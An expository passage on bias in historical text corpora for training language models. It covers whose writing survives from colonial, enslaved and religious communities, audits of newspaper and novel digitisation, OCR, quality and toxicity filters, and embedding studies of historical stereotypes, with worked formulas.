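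Sol Plaatje's *Mhudi*, one of the first novels in English by a Black South African, shows how a gatekeeper can affect a text that survives. Plaatje had finished it by about 1920, but Lovedale Press did not publish it until 1930. A typescript found in the 1970s differs considerably from the published book, and scholars disagree about whether the press or Plaatje made the changes. The 1930 version is now in the public domain in the United States. A corpus that ends in that year cannot include the typescript version, which was still unpublished.

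There is no overall count of books and newspapers by African authors comparable to the Indian catalogues. There also seems to be no count of how much of the English-language print about Africa or India came from people who lived under colonial rule.

### Black print in the United States

Nearly all enslaved Americans spoke English, but few were taught to read or write it, which helps explain why they are scarce among those who wrote old books. South Carolina made it a crime to teach enslaved people to write in 1740, and to teach them to read in 1834. Several other Southern states passed or tightened similar laws around 1830. Legislators were alarmed by an antislavery pamphlet that David Walker, a free Black man in Boston, published in 1829, and by the rebellion Nat Turner led in Virginia in 1831. Some enslaved people learned to read anyway, but in 1870, five years after abolition, about 80%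 of Black Americans were illiterate, compared with about 12% of white Americans.

These laws let us identify a selection effect without an opinion survey. In 1860, 57% of the people in South Carolina were enslaved. White South Carolinians printed a great deal in defence of slavery, and nobody there could openly publish an attack on it, so a corpus of the state's books and newspapers would lean heavily in its favour. Unless a large number of enslaved people approved of their own enslavement, most of the population did not share that view. Reweighting the state's own print could not correct the imbalance.

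Some people who escaped slavery or gained their freedom published their stories in the North or in Britain. The literary historian William Andrews counts about a hundred autobiographies by formerly enslaved people between 1760 and the end of the Civil War. Antislavery campaigners helped publish many of them, and the role of white editors in the writing varied widely. Frederick Douglass wrote his own *Narrative* (1845), and two white abolitionists vouched for him in opening statements. Sojourner Truth, who could not read or write, dictated hers to Olive Gilbert, a white abolitionist who told the story in the third person and added her own comments.

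Harriet Jacobs wrote *Incidents in the Life of a Slave Girl* (1861) herself. Her white editor, Lydia Maria Child, rearranged some material and persuaded her to drop a closing chapter on John Brown, who led an armed raid against slavery in 1859. For much of the twentieth century, many scholars thought the book was a novel by Child, until Jean Fagan Yellin established Jacobs's authorship in the 1980s. A count of Black authors made before then could easily have left Jacobs out.

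Another large set of testimony is free of copyright because workers on a federal programme collected it. Between 1936 and 1938 they interviewed more than 2,300 people who had been enslaved. Most of the interviewers were white, and many wrote down the answers in exaggerated dialect spelling. Elderly Black Southerners who depended on white neighbours or officials also had reason to be careful about what they told the interviewers.

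The literary historian Frances Smith Foster has argued that scholars gave slave narratives too much attention. In her account, early African American print grew largely out of Black churches and mutual-aid societies, whose members wrote for one another about faith, education, marriage and politics. She also recovered three novels that Frances Harper had serialized in the *Christian Recorder*, the newspaper of the African Methodist Episcopal Church, and that nobody had republished for more than a century.

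Eric Gardner has since written a full study of the *Recorder* and its readers, and in *Unexpected Places* (2009) he traced Black writing from cities such as St Louis and San Francisco that earlier scholars had mostly ignored. Lists of authors compiled from books alone miss much of this work. A national bibliography edited by James Danky in 1998 lists more than 6,000 African American newspapers and periodicals, but it covers 1827 to the 1990s, and many of the titles are too recent to be in the public domain.

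The best count of books is for novels. The History of Black Writing project has been searching for lost and neglected works by Black authors since 1983. Hill's *Rewriting history* reports that the project had catalogued more than 4,000 titles when it won a grant to find and digitise another 2,100. History of Black Writing's *Research + Publications* now puts the collection at nearly 7,000 novels, which the project is still digitising. The total includes modern novels, so it does not show the Black share of fiction before 1931. Library catalogues do not normally record an author's race, and there is no reliable figure for all American books of the period.

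For a long time, hardly any African American literature was available to train on. In *Black Book Interactive Project*, a grant application for work starting in 2016, Graham called the number of African American literary texts open to digital scholars "negligible". Electrostani's *Announcing* (2020) introduced a free corpus of African American literature from 1853 to 1929, drawn from Project Gutenberg, HathiTrust, the Library of Congress and other sources. Many of these texts were already online among far more books by white authors, so developers could have given them more weight in training once someone had identified them.

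### Religion as a subject

Religion was the largest subject in British publishing between 1814 and 1846, with about 20% of titles by Simon Eliot's count. By the 1870s its share had fallen to about 16% and fiction had overtaken it. These figures come from the book trade's own lists, which missed many cheap tracts and locally printed sermons, so the true share was probably higher.

Counting copies gives a different picture from counting titles. The British and Foreign Bible Society, founded in 1804, distributed more than 180 million Bibles, Testaments and separate parts of the Bible in its first hundred years, in hundreds of languages. The Religious Tract Society issued hundreds of millions of tracts and other publications over the same century. Most were small and flimsy, and readers threw them away. A library may keep one copy of a Bible that sold millions and no copy of a tract delivered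 to every house in a town. Cheap religious print therefore makes up a much smaller share of a corpus built from library books than it did of the print in Victorian homes, while a two-volume work of theology that sold 300 copies is included in full.

Commercial publishers promoted religious books, as charities did. Cassell had the idea for *The Life of Christ* (1874) and in 1870 offered the Anglican clergyman F. W. Farrar £500 to write it, plus £100 for a research trip to Palestine. *Mass markets* (2009), a chapter on religious publishing in a history of the British book trade, reports that heavy advertising made the book so successful that Farrar received £2,005 in all. He earned more than £4,300 from a later book on St Paul. Such sales show that many Victorians wanted to read about Christianity, which points to a period effect, although Cassell's money and advertising helped determine whose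 version they read.

### The religion of authors

A count of books by subject reveals little about what authors believed. Elizabeth Gaskell was a Unitarian minister's wife, and her religion is evident throughout *Mary Barton*, but the novel is counted as fiction. George Eliot had already lost her faith when she translated David Strauss's sceptical *Life of Jesus* in 1846, yet the book is counted as religion. Nobody has counted nineteenth-century British authors as a whole by denomination.

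The nearest substitute is to compare the population with the routes into authorship. On a Sunday in March 1851, the government counted attendances at every place of worship in England and Wales. The Church of England had about half of them and Catholic churches about 4%. Most of the rest were at the chapels of Nonconformists, Protestants outside the Church of England. Yet Oxford did not let Nonconformists, Catholics or Jews take a degree until 1854, nor Cambridge until 1856. Most of the mid-century historians and philosophers in Williams's sample went to one of the two, so Nonconformists were probably rarer among them than in the country as a whole.

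They were less scarce in print as a whole. Methodists, Baptists and Congregationalists ran their own magazines, publishing houses and newspapers, and their ministers published many sermons. Catholics and Jews had smaller presses in Britain, where the *Jewish Chronicle* began in 1841. But most of the world's Jews lived in eastern Europe and printed mainly in Yiddish and Hebrew. The many who emigrated took Yiddish print with them, and by the 1920s one Yiddish daily in New York was selling more than 200,000 copies. A corpus in English, German or Polish can therefore contain a lot of Christian writing about Jews and only a small part of what Jews wrote for each other.

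The same imbalance affects Hindus and Muslims. English readers could get their scriptures in translation, most notably in *The Sacred Books of the East*, which Oxford University Press published in 50 volumes between 1879 and 1910. Most of the translators were European. The series covers ancient texts, so it has almost nothing about how a Hindu or Muslim of the 1880s thought a daughter should be educated or a widow treated. Missionaries wrote about those questions constantly in English, usually to criticise. Some Indians answered them in English, including the reformer Rammohun Roy from the 1810s and Syed Ameer Ali, who defended Islam to Western readers in *The Spirit of Islam* (1891). Both belonged to a small English-educated elite, and much larger debates about religion went on in Bengali, Urdu and other Indian languages.

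Early bibliographers recorded some religious differences within Indian print. Long put books in a form of Bengali full of Persian and Arabic words into a separate class, "Musalman-Bangla Literature", and distinguished several Hindu movements. Murdoch put all Hindu works into one class and admitted that each movement could have filled a volume. A developer using Murdoch's labels could balance Hindu texts against Christian ones, but not one Hindu movement against another.

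A publisher's religion is an even weaker guide to the content of its books. Naval Kishore, a Hindu, ran a press in Lucknow that was one of the largest publishers of Islamic works in nineteenth-century India, including editions of the Qur'an.

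## Audits of what was digitised and what cleaning removes

A newspaper or book that survives in a library reaches a model only if someone chooses it for scanning, OCR software turns the page images into legible text, and the developer's cleaning programs keep that text. To measure what is lost at each step, researchers need a list of what existed beforehand, and few such lists exist. The best one for British newspapers was made for Victorian businesses that wanted to know where to advertise.

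### British newspapers and the press directories

Charles Mitchell's *Newspaper Press Directory* was first published in 1846 and became annual in 1856. It recorded each paper's price, place of publication and, in most cases, declared politics. In *Whose news?*, Beelen, Lawrence and colleagues (2025) matched the directories to about 1,600 digitised titles in the British Newspaper Archive, a subscription service built on the British Library's collection. They estimate that by 2021 the archive held roughly 20% of the newspaper titles once printed in Britain. The share falls almost continuously for papers from about 1860, and it is lower for London papers than for provincial ones.

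Editors described their own politics to the directories, which contain about 120 different labels. Beelen and colleagues reduced these to seven groups and compared each group's share of the digitised titles with its share of all titles listed. For almost the whole period, the Liberal share is about 10 percentage points higher among digitised titles than among all titles. Conservative papers are also over-represented, but by less. Papers that followed no party are under-represented. Neutral papers, which mostly kept out of politics altogether, are most under-represented for 1850 to 1875, and Independent papers for 1875 to 1900, generally by around 5 points each. Together these two groups made up a third of all titles from 1860, so the digitised press looks more partisan than the Victorian press as a whole.

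The order of scanning explains much of this. The first large projects began in 2004 to serve academic researchers, and they chose long-running, "serious" papers from different regions. Those papers tended to support a party. Once about a third of the titles were online, the priority shifted to people researching local and family history, and the number of Neutral papers rose steeply. As the archive grew, its political mix moved closer to that of the directories. But the early batches still circulate as separate datasets, so a developer who trains on one gets a more partisan set of papers than the full archive.

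Beelen and colleagues also checked whether the labels correspond to differences in content. They counted words month by month in 150 billion words of text and ranked each word by how consistently it was more common in one group of papers than in the others. Words such as "chapel", "Methodist", "miner" and "people" are more characteristic of the Liberal papers, while "diocese", "rector", "gentry" and "earl" are more characteristic of the Conservative ones. Neutral papers use more words about sport. A collection with a surplus of Liberal papers therefore contains more about Nonconformist religion and mentions working people more often. Because the method counts single words without their context, it doesn't show what the papers wrote about miners.

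The directories are a good but imperfect benchmark. They list titles, not issues, so a London daily counts the same as a small-town weekly, even though the daily would add more words to a training corpus. They left out several suffragette papers that are now in the archive. They start in 1846, so they also miss the illegal unstamped papers of the early 1830s that had closed by then. The findings apply only to Britain, while the largest newspaper sets in Common Corpus are American and French.

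### Three targets and a measure of distance

Judging whether a collection is biased requires a target mix, and Beelen and colleagues use three. Under proportional representation, the collection should match the directories. Under equal representation, each political group should have the same share. The reweighted target lies between the two, giving small groups more than their share of titles but less than large groups get.

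Beelen and colleagues added the last two measures because of the radical press, which in their grouping includes Chartist, socialist and labour papers. Most Victorians were working class, but few newspapers addressed them, and owners had commercial reasons to reflect the outlook of people with property. Radical titles are so rare in the directories that a collection without any could still get a nearly perfect proportional score. Beelen and colleagues find no overall bias against radical papers by the proportional measure, but they find under-representation by the other two. This under-representation shrinks between the 1850s and the 1870s and then grows again, although the small numbers make the trend uncertain. The results also depend on the grouping, which counts papers that called themselves simply "republican" as Liberal.

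Comparing a collection with the proportional target reveals only the selection during collecting and scanning, because the target already reflects the earlier selection that determined who could run a newspaper.

The Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how far a collection is from its target. Suppose a collection is 10% Liberal and 90% Conservative and the target is 50/50. The calculation has four steps:

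1. Average the two mixes, which gives 30% Liberal and 70% Conservative.
2. Compare the collection with that average. For each group, multiply its share by the base-2 logarithm of its share divided by the average share, then add the results: 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.3) + 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.7) = 0.168.
3. Do the same for the target: 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.3) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.7) = 0.126.
4. Take the mean of the two results, which is 0.147 bits.

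The sums in steps 2 and 3 are called Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergences. If p is the collection, q the target and m their average, the formula is JSD = ½KL(p‖m) + ½KL(q‖m). A score of 0 means the two mixes are identical, and 1 means they have no group in common. Comparing each mix with the average, rather than with the other mix, keeps the result finite when one of them lacks a group. The score doesn't show which way a collection leans. A collection that was 90% Liberal would also get 0.147, so Beelen and colleagues also calculate how much each political group contributes to the total.

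For the reweighted target, a group with c of the N titles in the directories gets a raw score of c/(N + c × p). Here p is a number the researcher chooses, whereas above it stood for the collection's mix. Dividing each raw score by the sum of all the raw scores gives each group's share. Because c is also in the denominator, the formula lowers the scores of large groups more than those of small ones.

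With counts of 900 and 100 and p = 1, the raw scores are 900/1,900 = 0.474 and 100/1,100 = 0.091, so the target shares are about 84% and 16%. With p = 10, the scores are 900/10,000 = 0.09 and 100/2,000 = 0.05, and the shares are about 64% and 36%. Setting p to 0 gives the proportional target, and a very large p gives nearly the equal target. A group with no titles in the directories has a target share of zero for any p.

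The choice of target can determine an audit's result. The table shows scores for a hypothetical collection that matches its directories exactly, with 90% of titles in one group and 10% in the other.

| Target | Target shares | Divergence (bits) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Proportional | 90/10 | 0 |
| Reweighted, p = 1 | 84/16 | 0.006 |
| Reweighted, p = 10 | 64/36 | 0.071 |
| Equal | 50/50 | 0.147 |

Data cannot settle the right value of p, because it reflects how much a researcher thinks minority papers ought to count. How representative the real archive appears also depends on the target. It becomes less representative by the proportional measure during the 1860s, when new papers were appearing fastest. The other two measures show it becoming more balanced over the century, probably in part because the press itself was more evenly divided by 1920. Beelen and colleagues use the targets to diagnose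 a collection and suggest that they could guide future scanning, which is different from using them as training weights.

### Which novels libraries scanned

Fiction can be checked in the same way, using a complete list of new British novels for 1838 and a similar one for 1836. In *What Library Digitization Leaves Out*, Riddell and Bassett (2020) took all 94 novels of 1838 (by their definition) and a random 32 from 1836. They searched Google Books, HathiTrust, the Internet Archive and the British Library for a complete scan of each first edition, and found one for 106 of the 126 novels (84%).

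| Author | One volume | Several volumes |
|---|---:|---:|
| Women | 19 of 28 (68%) | 20 of 22 (91%) |
| Men | 17 of 20 (85%) | 42 of 44 (95%) |
| Unknown | 5 of 9 (56%) | 3 of 3 (100%) |

Women wrote 40% of these novels and 37% of the scanned ones. This small gap is concentrated in single-volume novels, the less prestigious format. Riddell and Bassett calculate that a sample drawn from the digital libraries would contain about 17% too few single-volume novels by women and 13% too many multivolume novels by men. The numbers are small, and a novel whose first edition is missing may be online in a later edition.

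The skew seems to come from what libraries collected rather than what they chose to scan. Publishers had to send the British Library a copy of every book, so it should have owned all of these novels. Among the single-volume ones that Riddell and Bassett checked there, the library had scanned 18 of the 31 by women and 14 of the 27 by men, which gives no sign of a preference for men. American libraries had no such right to copies. Few first editions meant for British readers crossed the Atlantic, and those that did were books somebody thought worth the expense.

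Scanning practice can still distort a collection unintentionally. The British Library had scanned none of the 37 multivolume novels from 1836, but 20 of the 51 from 1838. Riddell and Bassett put the odds of this by chance at about 1 in 13,000 and have no explanation for it. A corpus made only from that library's scans would have no multivolume novels from 1836, although the digital libraries as a whole cover that format best.

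### When a library becomes a corpus

In *Characterizing the Google Books corpus*, Pechenick, Danforth and Dodds (2015) warn against inferring cultural history from Google's word counts. Their first reason is that a library holds one copy of a book whether or not it sold well. A prolific but unread author can therefore affect the counts more than a popular author who wrote one book. Books that sold well count for slightly more when the library also holds their reprints and new editions.

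Deduplication, a routine step in preparing training data, saves some computing but can also discard evidence of which books publishers found worth reprinting. Cargnelutti and colleagues found that 41,366 of the Harvard volumes, or 3.8%, probably repeat the text of another volume almost word for word. They left these volumes in the dataset and published a list of them.

Academic libraries also buy academic books. Pechenick and colleagues compared word frequencies between decades, using the same divergence measure as the newspaper study, and found that scientific and medical writing made up a growing share of the English Google Books data from about 1900. Capitalised "Figure", as used in captions, became more common than "figure" in the 1960s. Much of this growth came after the current public domain cutoff, but anyone who compares 1900 with 1930 in such a collection may still mistake an increase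 in the library's scientific journals for a change in public interests.

The published breakdown of Institutional Books shows that one university's library collection can differ widely from what people generally read. The breakdown covers all 1,075,899 volumes in Harvard's scanning project, about 91% of which are in the public dataset. After English, German and French, the most common languages are Italian (4% of tokens), Latin (3.2%) and Spanish (2.2%). Ten languages account for 90% of the text, none of them from India, East Asia or sub-Saharan Africa. Of the volumes with a usable date, 54% fall between 1880 and 1910.

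Language and literature make up 24% of volumes, law 13%, science 11%, and philosophy, psychology and religion together just under 12%. That last share is smaller than the one religion alone had in Simon Eliot's counts of British titles. The two sets of figures differ in country and method, but one would expect a university's collection to have a smaller share of religious books. Law has nearly five times as many volumes as political science, and it was among the professions that kept women out. A computer model assigned these subjects from catalogue details such as title and author. Its labels matched existing ones 97.8% of the time in a test, but librarians haven't checked the individual results.

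Harvard's choices can pass almost unchanged into a model. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a model trained on English text from 1700 to 1913. Harvard's Institutional Books supplied 97.7% of its 54 billion tokens. To increase variety, the developers added eight other historical collections and a British Library set of books. The additions include trial reports from the Old Bailey, London's main criminal court, where servants and labourers gave evidence. These reports are closer to working people's speech than nearly anything else in the corpus, but they make up only 0.07% of it, so they are unlikely to affect the model's views much.

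### OCR errors and OCR gates

OCR software makes more mistakes on some newspapers than on others. When Beelen and colleagues listed the words most typical of each political group of newspapers, many entries were misread words such as "yeeterday". These errors made up 42.5% of the Liberal list, 13% of the Neutral list and 1.5% of the Conservative list. Among the words typical of newspapers costing a penny or less, 38% were probably errors, compared with under 1% for more expensive ones.

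An error is listed if it is consistently more common in one group of newspapers than in the rest, so the percentages show where errors are concentrated, not how frequent they are. They do not mean that four words in ten are misread in a Liberal newspaper. Beelen and colleagues suspect that cheap newspapers used worse paper and ink, but they have not established the cause.

Bad OCR can make a text less useful for training, which the makers of the historical model talkie have tested. It removes the text from a corpus only if whoever builds the corpus applies an OCR gate, a rule that drops any document whose estimated OCR quality is below some threshold. Google applied a strict gate to its first public word counts, which cover about 5 million of the 15 million books it had scanned, chosen for the quality of their OCR and catalogue data. Google did not release the catalogue data with the counts,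 so outsiders can't easily check whose books made up the other 10 million.

A gate on British newspapers would probably remove cheap papers more often than expensive ones. It might also reduce the surplus of Liberal papers, so the mix of parties would improve while the mix of prices got worse. But Beelen and colleagues did not apply a gate, and there seems to be no published measurement of how one changes the share of women, workers or colonial subjects in a corpus.

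The result would also depend on the software that estimates the quality. Cargnelutti and colleagues scored the Harvard volumes with Google's measure and with OCRoscope, an open-source program. The averages were almost the same, at 88.4 and 88.2 out of 100, but the scores differed by about 10 points for books from the eighteenth and twentieth centuries. The same threshold could therefore keep many of those books under one tool and exclude them under the other. OCRoscope also relies on a language detector that covers only about 80 languages, while the collection contains text in 379, so a clean scan in one of the remaining languages might be scored as gibberish.

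Harvard's team published the scores and left the decision to users. Its own cleaning rejoined broken lines and removed some page numbers and running heads, cutting less than 1% of the characters. The team processed only text in the five most common languages, so the rest is rougher.

### Quality filters

Developers who train on web pages usually apply a quality filter, a program that scores each document and removes those with low scores. Some filters use fixed rules about length, symbols or repeated lines, while others learn to recognise text that resembles chosen examples of good writing. Filters can remove most of the text. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), a rule against repetition left 45% of a pool of web text, and the process used to make the DCLM-Baseline dataset left 2.1%. The same experiments suggest that pretraining tolerates poor text surprisingly well, which weakens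 the case for removing so much of it.

A stricter quality filter magnifies small differences between groups. Suppose that quality scores follow a bell curve in two groups of writers, with the same spread, but the second group's average is 0.3 standard deviations lower. A filter that keeps 50% of the first group's documents will keep 38% of the second's, while one that keeps only 2% of the first group's will keep about 0.9% of the second's. Tightening the filter alone reduces the second group's chance of getting through, relative to the first's, from about three-quarters to less than half.

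Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, looked for such differences in modern American writing. They rebuilt the filter that OpenAI had described for its model GPT-3 and ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 high school newspapers. The filter scores a document by its resemblance to Wikipedia, books and web pages popular on Reddit. Larger schools got higher scores, as did schools in richer, more urban and better-educated places, but each effect was modest. The average score was 1 percentage point higher where local house prices were twice as high, and about 7 points higher in an entirely urban county than in an entirely rural one. Together, the factors explained only 14% of the variation between schools.

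Subject and style affected the scores more. Opinion pieces about the presidential election scored 35 points higher than pieces about food. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered a score by 5 points, and doubling the length raised it by 9. The scores did not reflect accuracy, since articles from reliable and unreliable news outlets scored about the same.

In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) used a much larger sample of 10.3 million websites whose owners had described themselves. They tested ten filters, some for quality and some for detecting English. One set of quality rules removed 19% of pages from sites about law but 47% from sites about women's fashion. It removed 16% of counsellors' pages and 42% of jewellery designers'. Removal rates varied less between world regions, from 26% for northern Europe to 31% for eastern Asia. Some language detectors also removed English pages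 from countries where English is not the main language, because they assign each page only one language.

None of these three studies used old print. On old print, a penalty for "I" might remove more working-class autobiographies, a penalty for short texts might remove more handbills and letters to the editor, and a language detector might reject the mixed Xhosa and English of *Imvo Zabantsundu*. But a bishop's sermon from 1850 does not look much like Wikipedia either, so a filter could reject both the sermon and a weaver's autobiography. One easy test would be to run the GPT-3 filter on the 1838 novels, whose authors' sex and class are mostly known.

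### Toxicity filters

Quality filters don't reliably remove hateful text. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) reports that filters trained to recognise good writing left most of the toxic material in a web sample. Such filters would probably also miss racist essays in nineteenth-century books, because practised writers wrote many of them.

Filters aimed at toxic text can also remove harmless writing by the people they are meant to protect. The simplest kind deletes any page containing a word from a list. C4, a widely used web corpus, was filtered this way. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) compared it with a version that skipped the list. Their figures imply that the list removed about 8% of all documents but 37% of those a classifier had identified as African American Language, the variety of English that many Black Americans speak. The classifier was unreliable,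 and human readers found no features of that variety in more than half of the documents they checked. But most of the 16 other filters Deas and colleagues tested were also more likely to keep text in the English associated with white Americans than text in African American Language.

There is direct evidence that modern toxicity filters misjudge old text, but none showing whose writing they remove. In *Toxicity of the Commons*, Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024) tested a classifier trained on web text, using samples from Common Corpus. It gave higher toxicity scores to passages with many capital letters and to harmless uses of words such as "fear" and "army". Word lists did no better. In one set of historical newspapers, "bitch", a common entry on such lists, always referred to a dog or another animal.

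They therefore built a classifier for old text, called Celadon. Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta, first labelled about 2 million passages from 13 collections in nine languages. It rated each passage from 0 to 3 for violence and for prejudice about race or origin, gender or sexuality, religion, and disability. They then trained Celadon to reproduce these ratings. According to Langlais and colleagues, Celadon takes 5 minutes to process 100,000 passages, while Llama takes 3.4 hours. Human readers labelled only 15 passages, which were used to choose the language model and refine its instructions, so the standard of toxicity that Celadon applies comes largely from Llama.

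For each kind of prejudice, generally less than 5% of passages scored above 0. Arnett and colleagues had deliberately set a high bar for scoring above 0, and a score of 0 can include text that mentions a stereotype without endorsing it. A filter built on these ratings would probably leave in most everyday Victorian assumptions about women or empire and mainly catch open hostility. Arnett and colleagues planned to add content warnings to mildly toxic passages and have a model rewrite the worst ones before returning them to the corpus, though rewriting would spoil those passages for historians.

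Violence had the most scores above 0, because Llama gave them to almost any description of a violent event. A filter with a low threshold for violence might therefore remove antislavery writing and keep defences of slavery. Frederick Douglass described whippings in detail so that readers would know about them, while a planter could defend slavery for a whole chapter without describing any violence. Arnett and colleagues report scores by collection, not by author, so their results don't show how often this would happen.

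## Measurements of attitudes in the old text itself

Counts of authors and audits of scans show whose writing a corpus holds, but not what attitudes it contains. Nobody can read hundreds of billions of tokens, so researchers measure attitudes with software, without needing to train a chatbot. Most studies look at which words appear in the same contexts as words for a group of people, such as women or the Irish. Others use a program to grade passages for prejudice.

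### How an association score works

A word embedding represents each word in a corpus as a list of numbers, called a vector. Word2vec, a common program for making embeddings, starts with random vectors and goes through the text, adjusting each word's vector to better predict the neighbouring words. Words used in similar contexts, such as "cottage" and "farmhouse", end up with similar vectors, even if they never appear in the same sentence.

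The usual measure of likeness is cosine similarity. To calculate it, multiply the two vectors number by number, add the results, and divide by the product of the vectors' lengths. Two vectors that point in the same direction score 1, and two at right angles score 0. Real vectors often have 100 or 300 numbers, but two are enough for an invented example:

| Word | Vector | Length | Similarity to "she" | Similarity to "he" | Score |
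|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| she | (3, 4) | 5 | – | – | – |
| he | (4, 3) | 5 | – | – | – |
| kitchen | (5, 12) | 13 | 63/65 = 0.97 | 56/65 = 0.86 | +0.11 |
| lawyer | (15, 8) | 17 | 77/85 = 0.91 | 84/85 = 0.99 | −0.08 |

For "kitchen" and "she", the sum is 3 × 5 + 4 × 12 = 63 and the lengths multiply to 5 × 13 = 65, so the similarity is 63/65, or about 0.97. The association score is a word's similarity to "she" minus its similarity to "he". By this score, "kitchen" leans female and "lawyer" leans male. Real studies average over lists of words for each group, so that the result doesn't depend on any single word.

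A score like this does not show what a writer thought, because a sermon telling women to stay in the kitchen and a pamphlet telling them to leave it would both raise the score for "kitchen".

### Two centuries of English-language books

In *Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes*, Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2018) used nine sets of embeddings, one for each decade from the 1910s to the 1990s, trained on Google Books and a collection of historical American English. In the earliest set, the adjectives most associated with women were "charming", "placid" and "delicate". For Asian people, whom they tracked through 20 mostly Chinese surnames, the top three were "irresponsible", "envious" and "barbaric". By 1990, "inhibited" and "passive" topped the Asian list. They could not do the same for Black Americans, whose surnames overlap too much with those of white Americans,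 and they warn that the ranking of any single word is noisy.

They also compared the scores with records from outside the text. In every decade, occupations with a larger share of women in the census scored closer to words for women. But with all decades combined, the census share explained only about 24% of the variation in scores, and occupations with equal numbers of men and women still scored closer to words for men. In modern news text, people's ratings of how "male" or "female" a job seemed matched the scores better than the census did. The scores therefore seem to reflect stereotypes as well as facts about who did which job.

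The evidence on attitudes in old text is more limited. The earliest survey that Garg and colleagues could use dates from 1933, when researchers asked Princeton undergraduates which traits they associated with various ethnic groups. Answers about Chinese people from this survey and two later ones explained about 15% of the variation in the scores. Changes in the answers between 1933 and 1969 explained 47% of the variation in how the scores changed. Even the first survey came after the current American public domain cutoff, and Princeton students were not typical of the American public. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that text from 1910 may not fully match popular attitudes at the time.

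Charlesworth, Caliskan and Banaji (2022), in *Historical representations of social groups across 200 years of word embeddings*, went back to 1800, using embeddings from 850 billion words of Google Books. They recorded which of about 600 character traits and 14,000 other words were closest to each of 14 groups, without choosing stereotypes to look for in advance. At least half of a group's top words changed from one decade to the next, but the average pleasantness of those words, based on existing ratings, generally stayed the same. If that holds for a training corpus, moving its cutoff from 1884 to 1930 would change which stereotypes it contained more than how unkind they were.

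Over the whole two centuries, the text associated the poor with the most negative traits, followed by Black, Hispanic and Irish people. The traits for the three ethnic groups mostly concerned bad character, such as "deceitful", while those for the poor concerned incapacity, such as "helpless". The most positive traits went with fat people, men and the rich. In the early decades, fatness suggested prosperity and good humour. The scores can't show whether the contempt for the poor is there because few authors came from poor families, since nobody has a comparable body of text in which the poor of 1850 described themselves.

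Charlesworth and colleagues accept that Google Books draws on an unrepresentative set of authors. They repeated the analysis on a smaller collection balanced by genre and got similar results, but balancing genres does not correct for the authors' gender or wealth. In *The Geometry of Culture*, Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans used a century of books to measure how words were associated with class. They took the difference between the vectors for words such as "rich" and "poor", placed other words along the resulting line, and checked the associations against surveys.

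### Irish and Jewish characters in Victorian novels

Averages over all books can hide differences in how writers saw the groups they treated as outsiders. Insight Centre's *Insight Culture* (2022) describes the VICTEUR project, in which Gerardine Meaney, Derek Greene and others study migrants in 35,918 volumes of nineteenth-century fiction from the British Library. They tracked the words associated with Irishness and Jewishness and found a marked difference in how novelists saw the two groups.

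Their main example is Anthony Trollope, who had worked in Ireland and wanted to show that Irishmen could succeed in London. His Palliser novels treat the political ambitions of the Irishman Phineas Finn sympathetically, but they portray Joseph Emilius, a Jewish immigrant from Prague who has become an Anglican clergyman, as a collection of antisemitic stereotypes. When someone murders a politician in *Phineas Redux*, suspicion falls on both men.

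The account is an early progress report without scores, so it is weaker evidence than the studies of Google Books. It does show that "prejudice against foreigners" is too broad a category for an audit, because a developer who tested a Victorian corpus only on Irish characters could miss much of its antisemitism.

### Race and gender in Caribbean newspapers

Borenstein, Stańczak and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Intersectional Biases in Historical Documents*, studied about 13,000 issues of English-language newspapers from the colonial Caribbean, most published between 1770 and 1876. Besides embeddings, they used a more direct method, in which software found the people mentioned, sorted them by gender and race using keywords, and collected the adjectives used to describe them.

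They then calculated pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often an adjective describes a group with how often it would by chance. The formula is PMI(a, w) = log[p(a, w) / (p(a) × p(w))], where a is the group and w is the word. Suppose 10% of all adjectives describe women, and 1% of all adjectives are "brave". By chance, 0.1% would be "brave" describing a woman. If the true figure is 0.05%, the ratio is one half, and the PMI with base-2 logarithms is −1. A PMI of 0 means no association.

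"Brave" and "ingenious" tended to be associated with white men, while "active" and "tall" tended to be associated with non-white men. "Beautiful" and "pretty" tended to be associated with white women but not with non-white women, so a study of gender alone would have reported a pattern that applied only to white people.

The adjectives describing non-white women were the most pleasant of any group, and those describing non-white men were the least pleasant. Borenstein and colleagues suspect that this is because of advertisements offering enslaved women for sale or hire, in which an agreeable temper raised the price. If they are right, the women's favourable score reflects slaveholders' sales pitches, and a model that learned the same association would have learned it from those pitches.

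The software found roughly 600,000 people and classed only 8,525 of them (1.4%) as non-white, including 1,548 women, although people of African descent were a large majority in most of these colonies. Part of the gap arises because the software counted everyone as white unless a keyword indicated otherwise. But the source is also very one-sided, since European colonists wrote most of the newspapers and only wealthy people, nearly all of them white men, could afford the advertisements that fill much of the space. The results describe how this small group wrote about everyone else and shouldn't be read as the attitudes of the Caribbean as a whole.

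### Japanese books and magazines

One of the few long studies outside Europe and America also uses out-of-copyright text. In *Gendered Cultural Discourse in Japan across the Prewar–Postwar Transition*, Sakai, Kwak and colleagues (2025) trained a separate embedding for each year from 1900 to 1999 on word counts from Japan's national library, then dropped 1999 because its embedding was poor. They scored words for home, work and politics with the method in the worked example, using 20 pairs of gender words.

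Words for home leaned strongly female throughout, with no significant trend. Words for work and politics leaned male most of the time, but they drifted away from women until 1944 and back towards them after 1945, when Japanese women gained the vote and new legal rights at work. If a developer stopped at 1944, the corpus would show politics becoming more male, with no sign that the trend was about to reverse.

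The scores for 18 occupations had a correlation of 0.364 with women's share of those jobs, meaning the share explained about 13% of the variation. The Japanese census figures by gender start only in 1940, so this check, too, covers very little of the older text.

Sakai and colleagues also used library records to estimate the gender of book authors, and found that between 66% and 92% were male, depending on the year. They point out that this may reflect who wrote books in Japan at the time, and not only a fault in the collection. That is fair, but it leaves open what Japanese women thought. The share of male authors also varied a good deal over the century while the mix of subjects stayed stable, so some of the change in the scores could come from a change in who was writing.

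### Grading passages for prejudice

Association scores cannot identify which documents are openly hostile. The ratings that Llama 3.1 gave to passages from Common Corpus, which Arnett and colleagues used to train Celadon, can do this. The scores mean:

| Score | Meaning |
|---:|---|
| 0 | Mentions a stereotype or violence objectively, without promoting it |
| 1 | Implies a prejudice or suggests violence without stating it |
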